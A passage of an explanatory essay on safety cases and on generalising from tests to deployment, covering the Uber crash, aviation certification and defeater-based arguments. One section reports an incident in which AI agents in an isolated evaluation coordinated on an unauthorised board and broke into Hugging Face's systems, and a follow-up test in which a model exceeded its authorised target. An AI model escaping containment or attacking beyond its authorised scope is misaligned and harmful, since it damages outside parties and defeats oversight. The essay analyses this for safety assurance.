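A person with a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and Barnes would expect people to disagree about which word applies. The car did not need to settle this to avoid the woman. If it had kept her earlier positions when her classification changed, it could have detected that something was moving into its lane. Instead, the designers had made a safe response depend on stable classification.

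The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking at false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour and was about 21 metres from Herzberg when its software detected the emergency. By a rough calculation, if the brakes had acted at once with the force typical of a hard stop on a dry road, the car would have reached the point of impact about 0.7 seconds later than it did. Police calculated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear, which takes about half a second. She might therefore have escaped, though real brakes take a moment to reach full force and she might have changed her pace.

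The human operator could also have prevented the crash. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and records indicate her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no system for checking that they were paying attention. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Removing any one of these causes might have saved Herzberg, so investigators can't decide from a reconstruction alone which deserves the most blame.

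Uber's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that many runs without a death would support a rate below one death in about 17,000 runs, but only for cars with the same software and the same number of operators. The accident was hardly epistemic in Downer's sense. Operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and were trained to watch for them, so Uber already knew about the condition that its software handled badly.

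### The Hugging Face incident

A test of AI agents can itself cause an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was supposed to be closed off from the outside world. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible.

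OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside a brief independent investigation by METR. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Investigators can establish these figures without knowing why the agents acted as they did.

It is harder to establish why the agents attacked, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. METR said the attack seemed to be driven mainly by attempts to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than by attempts to steal the answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would leave the agents with much the same reason to look outside the test.

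Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents (58%) were involved. The agents were exchanging messages, so a few could have persuaded or instructed many others. The incident may therefore be statistically closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions, and 58% is not the probability that a single agent would attack another company.

Investigators of an AI failure can keep an exact copy of the model and run it many times. The engineers who tested the Comet lacked this advantage, because no two aircraft have quite the same cracks. Investigators still have to imitate the model's surroundings, since they cannot let it attack a real company again. In OpenAI's later test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target, which is good evidence that such behaviour was not a fluke. The test does not show which features of the original evaluation caused the attack. To find out, investigators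 would have to change the features one at a time, for example by running the same agents with and without a shared message board.

Such reconstructions may also become less reliable with time. Unlike an O-ring tested after the Challenger accident, a new language model may have learned about the Hugging Face incident from its training data. If it recognises the reconstruction, its good behaviour will be weak evidence that the developer has fixed the problem.

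## Writing the similarity judgement into a safety case

After a failure, investigators often find an assumption that somebody could have questioned beforehand. For example, FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for a pilot to notice and respond to a fault, and the reviewers of the 737 MAX could find no studies to support that figure. A safety case is a way to set out such assumptions while there is still time to check them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have required them for decades.

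In their study of military agents, Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the garden lamp, the claim is that it will survive rain, and the evidence is that twenty lamps stayed dry inside when tested. The argument is that an hour under the nozzle is like rain in every respect that affects whether water gets in. The similarity judgement is part of this argument, which they consider the weak part of a safety case for AI agents. If the argument is weak, a developer can run every test it promised and still have little reason to expect the same results in the field.

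*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) contains the same kind of judgement. The plan is to make a model honest by training it to debate. The case rests on four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that a good debater is mostly honest, that the model will not become much less honest once people use it, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The third claim is a projection from training, which the plan supports by continuing to train the model after release. The fourth means that the other three have less to establish, but also that the case cannot cover any use in which one lie could be disastrous.

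### Recording reasons for doubt

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, has warned that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, reverses the task. Engineers list reasons why the claim might be false or badly supported, and gain confidence by eliminating them one at a time. Each reason is a defeater, and it can attack the case in one of three places:

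| What the defeater attacks | Example for the lamp | What could eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim ("rebutting") | Customers have returned lamps with water inside | An inspection that finds the returned lamps had cracked when customers dropped them |
| The evidence ("undermining") | The technician opened the lamps so late that small leaks had dried | A strip inside each lamp that changes colour when wet |
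| The step from evidence to claim ("undercutting") | Gusts push water past the seal, and the nozzle makes no gusts | A spray test with a strong fan |

Doubts about similarity are mostly undercutting defeaters. If the engineer eliminates only the doubts about customers' returns and late opening, she can be sure of her nozzle result but still know little about what will happen in a windy garden.

Goodenough and his colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that have been eliminated, such as two out of three. This is not a probability, because the remaining defeater may be the only one that matters. An engineer can also easily inflate the count by splitting one trivial defeater into ten and eliminating them all.

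Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby adopted defeaters in Assurance 2.0, a method they began publishing in 2020. They build the argument from a few standard steps. One of these, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing, such as the lamps on sale, with a claim about another, such as the lamps in the test. Engineers must justify each substitution separately, so the similarity judgement has its own place in the document and its own evidence.

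A reviewer who doubts a step records the doubt there as a defeater, and the team investigates. If the team can refute the doubt, its reasons for rejecting it stay in the file, where later reviewers can check or challenge them with further defeaters. If the doubt is correct, the team changes the design or the claim. A doubt that the team can neither refute nor remove may remain as a "residual doubt", as long as somebody explains why the risk is acceptable.

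Bloomfield and Rushby call their standard for a finished case "indefeasibility", meaning that reviewers should be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. As a finitist would point out, new information could still overturn any judgement about the real world. The standard is more reasonable as a rule for when to stop looking for doubts, though its name suggests a finality that no review can provide.

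A safety case can also take the right form and still fail if nobody has the duty, and enough time, to investigate the doubts it records. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards unresolved, and that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about thirty years.

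### A declaration for one AI system

In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds proposes a similar record for AI evaluations, the "projectibility declaration". Evaluators complete it before they see the final test results. They begin with one claim that observations could contradict. They then state the system, cases, operating conditions, outcome and period, first for what they tested and then for what the claim covers. This exposes mismatches that a shared name can hide, as when "the model" means a bare model in the test and a model with a database and a human reviewer in use.

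Next, they name the extension, the kind of step they are taking beyond the test. A step to more questions of the same type needs different evidence from a step to a new site or a later year. They also list the defeaters and who could supply evidence about each.

Suppose, for example, that a water company wants a language model to sort customers' emails, so that reports of possible contamination reach an engineer within an hour. Clerks will reread the emails that the model marks as routine. The company's declaration might include these entries:

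| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the emails in English that report possible contamination, fewer than 1 in 100 will fail to reach an engineer within an hour |
| What the company tests | The current model and instructions, with the clerks' checks; 600 reports from 2025, mixed with routine emails at the usual volume |
| What the claim covers | The same model, instructions and checks; all such reports in the first half of 2027 |
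| Extension | From past emails to future ones |
| Defeaters | A flood multiplies the number of emails; the clerks check less carefully once they trust the model; the supplier changes the model |
| Evidence, and who can supply it | The company can replay a week of flooding at full volume and hide test reports among routine emails; only the supplier can give notice of changes to the model |
| Decision rule | Supported if the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is below 1%; defeated if the lower 95% bound is above 1%; otherwise unresolved |
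| Reasons to test again | A new model, new instructions, a new service area, or any missed report |

If the model and clerks together miss one of the 600 reports, the upper bound is about 0.8% and the result supports the claim. Two misses raise the bound to just over 1%, so the claim is unresolved, and it takes eleven misses to defeat it. Because the company chose the rule beforehand, it cannot decide afterwards that two misses are close enough to a pass. (These figures treat the reports as independent. If fifty of them came from one burst pipe, the test would contain less evidence than the number 600 suggests.)

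### Two sound results that may not combine

A declaration covers one inference, but a safety case usually joins several. Reynolds argues that good support for two inferences does not automatically support the conclusion drawn from both. Reynolds's example is legal research tools that sellers advertised as free of "hallucinations" (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. An independent evaluation later found that tools from two leading suppliers hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been excellent, but the sellers offered no measurements of what their products did with them.

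Sometimes two studies leave a gap between what they cover. In one of Reynolds's invented cases, one study finds that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it is given the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a tool that finds its own texts. Both figures could be true while a fifth of the finished memos overlook a decisive court ruling, because neither study measured omissions.

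The problem is harder to notice when both studies measure the same thing. Suppose that the water company had tested its model and its clerks separately. The model missed 2% of contamination reports, and the clerks caught 90% of the reports that the company had hidden among routine emails. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 2% × 10% = 0.2%, well within the limit. But the correct formula is

final miss rate = share the model misses × share of those that the clerks also miss

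and the clerks' test did not use the model's own misses. Suppose that nine-tenths of the hidden reports mentioned brown or foul-smelling water and the rest only hinted at a problem. The clerks caught 96% of the plain reports and 36% of the hints, which averages 90%. If the model misses only hints, the clerks will miss 64% of what it misses, and the final rate is 2% × 64% ≈ 1.3%. That is over six times the first estimate and above the limit.

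The company can avoid this difficulty by testing the model and clerks together, as its declaration requires. Reynolds calls this "replacement", because direct evidence from the intended setting replaces the chain of inferences. It is often the better choice for a single decision, although the result would be much less informative for another water company.

### Narrowing the claim

A developer that cannot support a broad claim can make a narrower one. The water company's claim covers only emails in English, and only for six months. Makers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself. When German regulators approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021, for instance, it could take over only on certain motorways and at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour.

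A narrow domain leaves fewer differences between test and use to overlook, but only if somebody keeps the system inside it. Patriot crews took their system outside its domain when they left their batteries running for days. People also have to interpret the limits. On the night before the Challenger launch, a range of 40 to 90°F could refer to the propellant or to the O-rings. Even an automatic check can miss cases. If 5% of the company's emails are in other languages and a filter stops 98% of them, one email in 1,000 still reaches the model from outside its domain, and the tests don't show how the model will handle it.

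Richard and colleagues think testers could support some narrow claims about agents if testing methods mature. Their examples include claims about a bounded mission, limits that software enforces while the agent runs, and how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. They recommend that where testers cannot produce the evidence, the approval should expire under stated conditions and a named person or body should own the remaining risk.

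OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some models it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if a new connection to other software increases the risk. Both kinds of trigger are useful, because a product may change every few weeks between scheduled reviews, and an agent's memory may gradually alter its behaviour without any declared change.

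An evaluator can also avoid a failure by narrowing the claim until it passes. If the water company's model fails on vague emails, the company could limit its claim to clear ones. The new claim might be true, but it would be useless, since nobody knows which emails are vague until someone has read them. Declaring the claim in advance makes this kind of narrowing easier to notice.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

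On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the company proposed that developers write a structured safety case before starting this training on a frontier model, and that the training pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time.

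The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as the main safeguards. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work cannot proceed. Treating evaluation awareness as a defeater with a stated limit is better than mentioning it as a caveat, but the threshold will be only as reliable as the measurement of awareness.

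OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the projection from training to customers' use. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposals might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if developers fully adopted them.

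OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it keeps frontier models off the live internet. After release, it depends more on the model's own alignment. Containment is sensible, but it makes training less like use. A model that has never had live internet access has given little direct evidence of how it will behave online, so the review before each new stage has to examine a large change in conditions.

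OpenAI's leaders then proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how to enforce this. They would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new review, unless other evaluations detected the change.

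### Judging the people who vouch for the system

Somebody also has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. Aviation regulators rely on similar rules about who makes the judgement and what they stand to lose.

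Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, found that the FAA delegates most of the work of approving new airliners to the manufacturers' own engineers. These "designees" usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturers pay them. The FAA had about three designees for each member of its certification staff in 1980, and eleven by 1992. Government auditors concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

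Delegating saves the FAA money, but Downer thinks it would have to delegate even with unlimited funds, because its staff lack the close familiarity that comes from building a system. When Boeing developed an advanced flight management system for the 747-400, FAA staff did not know it well enough to contribute meaningfully to the test requirements. They could still find out which engineers were careful and honest, and whether colleagues trusted them. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation, because the FAA judges aircraft by judging the people who vouch for them. Before he worked on Assurance 2.0, Rushby similarly wrote that assessors of extremely reliable systems look at how hard the engineers tried, since nobody can measure how well they have done.

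One worry is that the designees work for the companies whose products they approve. Defenders answer that crashes are ruinous for manufacturers too. After a series of accidents damaged the DC-10's reputation, airlines cancelled options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because manufacturers also face strong competition and may stake the whole company on a new design's commercial success. The 737 MAX later supported his caution, since Boeing's employees worried that calling MCAS new might bring extra certification work.

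Trusted experts may also all overlook the same thing. Downer describes campaigners who wanted smoke hoods and backward-facing seats in airliners, because many people survive the impact of a crash but die in the fire. The FAA and the industry defined a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, which made it hard for the FAA to argue for such measures. Choosing the most respected engineers would not have corrected this, because they mostly accepted the same definition.

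A written case and a judgement of character can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An outsider who cannot assess a turbine blade can still ask why a defeater has been open for a year and who decided it was harmless. Aviation regulators choose their designees and can check the designees' judgement against decades of service records. The managers who would review OpenAI's training runs work for the company, and nobody has a comparable record of whose judgements about frontier models turned out to be right. An outside body could help with the reviewers' lack of independence. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

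### The defeaters nobody imagined

All these methods depend on people listing their doubts, so they cannot address a doubt that nobody thought of. When OpenAI let employees use its long-running model in 2026, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. A declaration written the week before would probably have left out the same failures. A long list of closed defeaters may even increase the danger if it makes people feel that they have thought of everything.

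Reynolds concedes that a declaration cannot guarantee that evaluators have anticipated every important difference. It makes their commitments visible, so that other people can add to the list, and any later failure reopens the parts of the argument that it affects. Reynolds also recommends sampling real cases from the intended use, which does not depend on the list. For example, lamps left in gardens over a winter will encounter slugs even if the safety case does not mention them. Such sampling will still miss conditions that are rare or have not yet arisen.

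Another answer is to state how much doubt remains. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a starting probability that the system has no serious fault, and Bloomfield and Rushby use the safety case to support that probability. The probability has to allow for doubts nobody has listed, and the case gives little help in estimating them.

Reviewers can get a rough idea of what is missing by having two teams list defeaters separately. Suppose that one team finds 20 and the other 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the defeaters, then

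estimated total = 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25

Together the teams have listed 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, which suggests that about two are missing. Software inspectors have used this method to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently, but people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, as the 27 student programmers did. Their lists will then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. Choosing a second team with different experience is therefore more useful than enlarging the first. For the water company, a clerk who has answered emails during a flood may add more to the list than another AI specialist.
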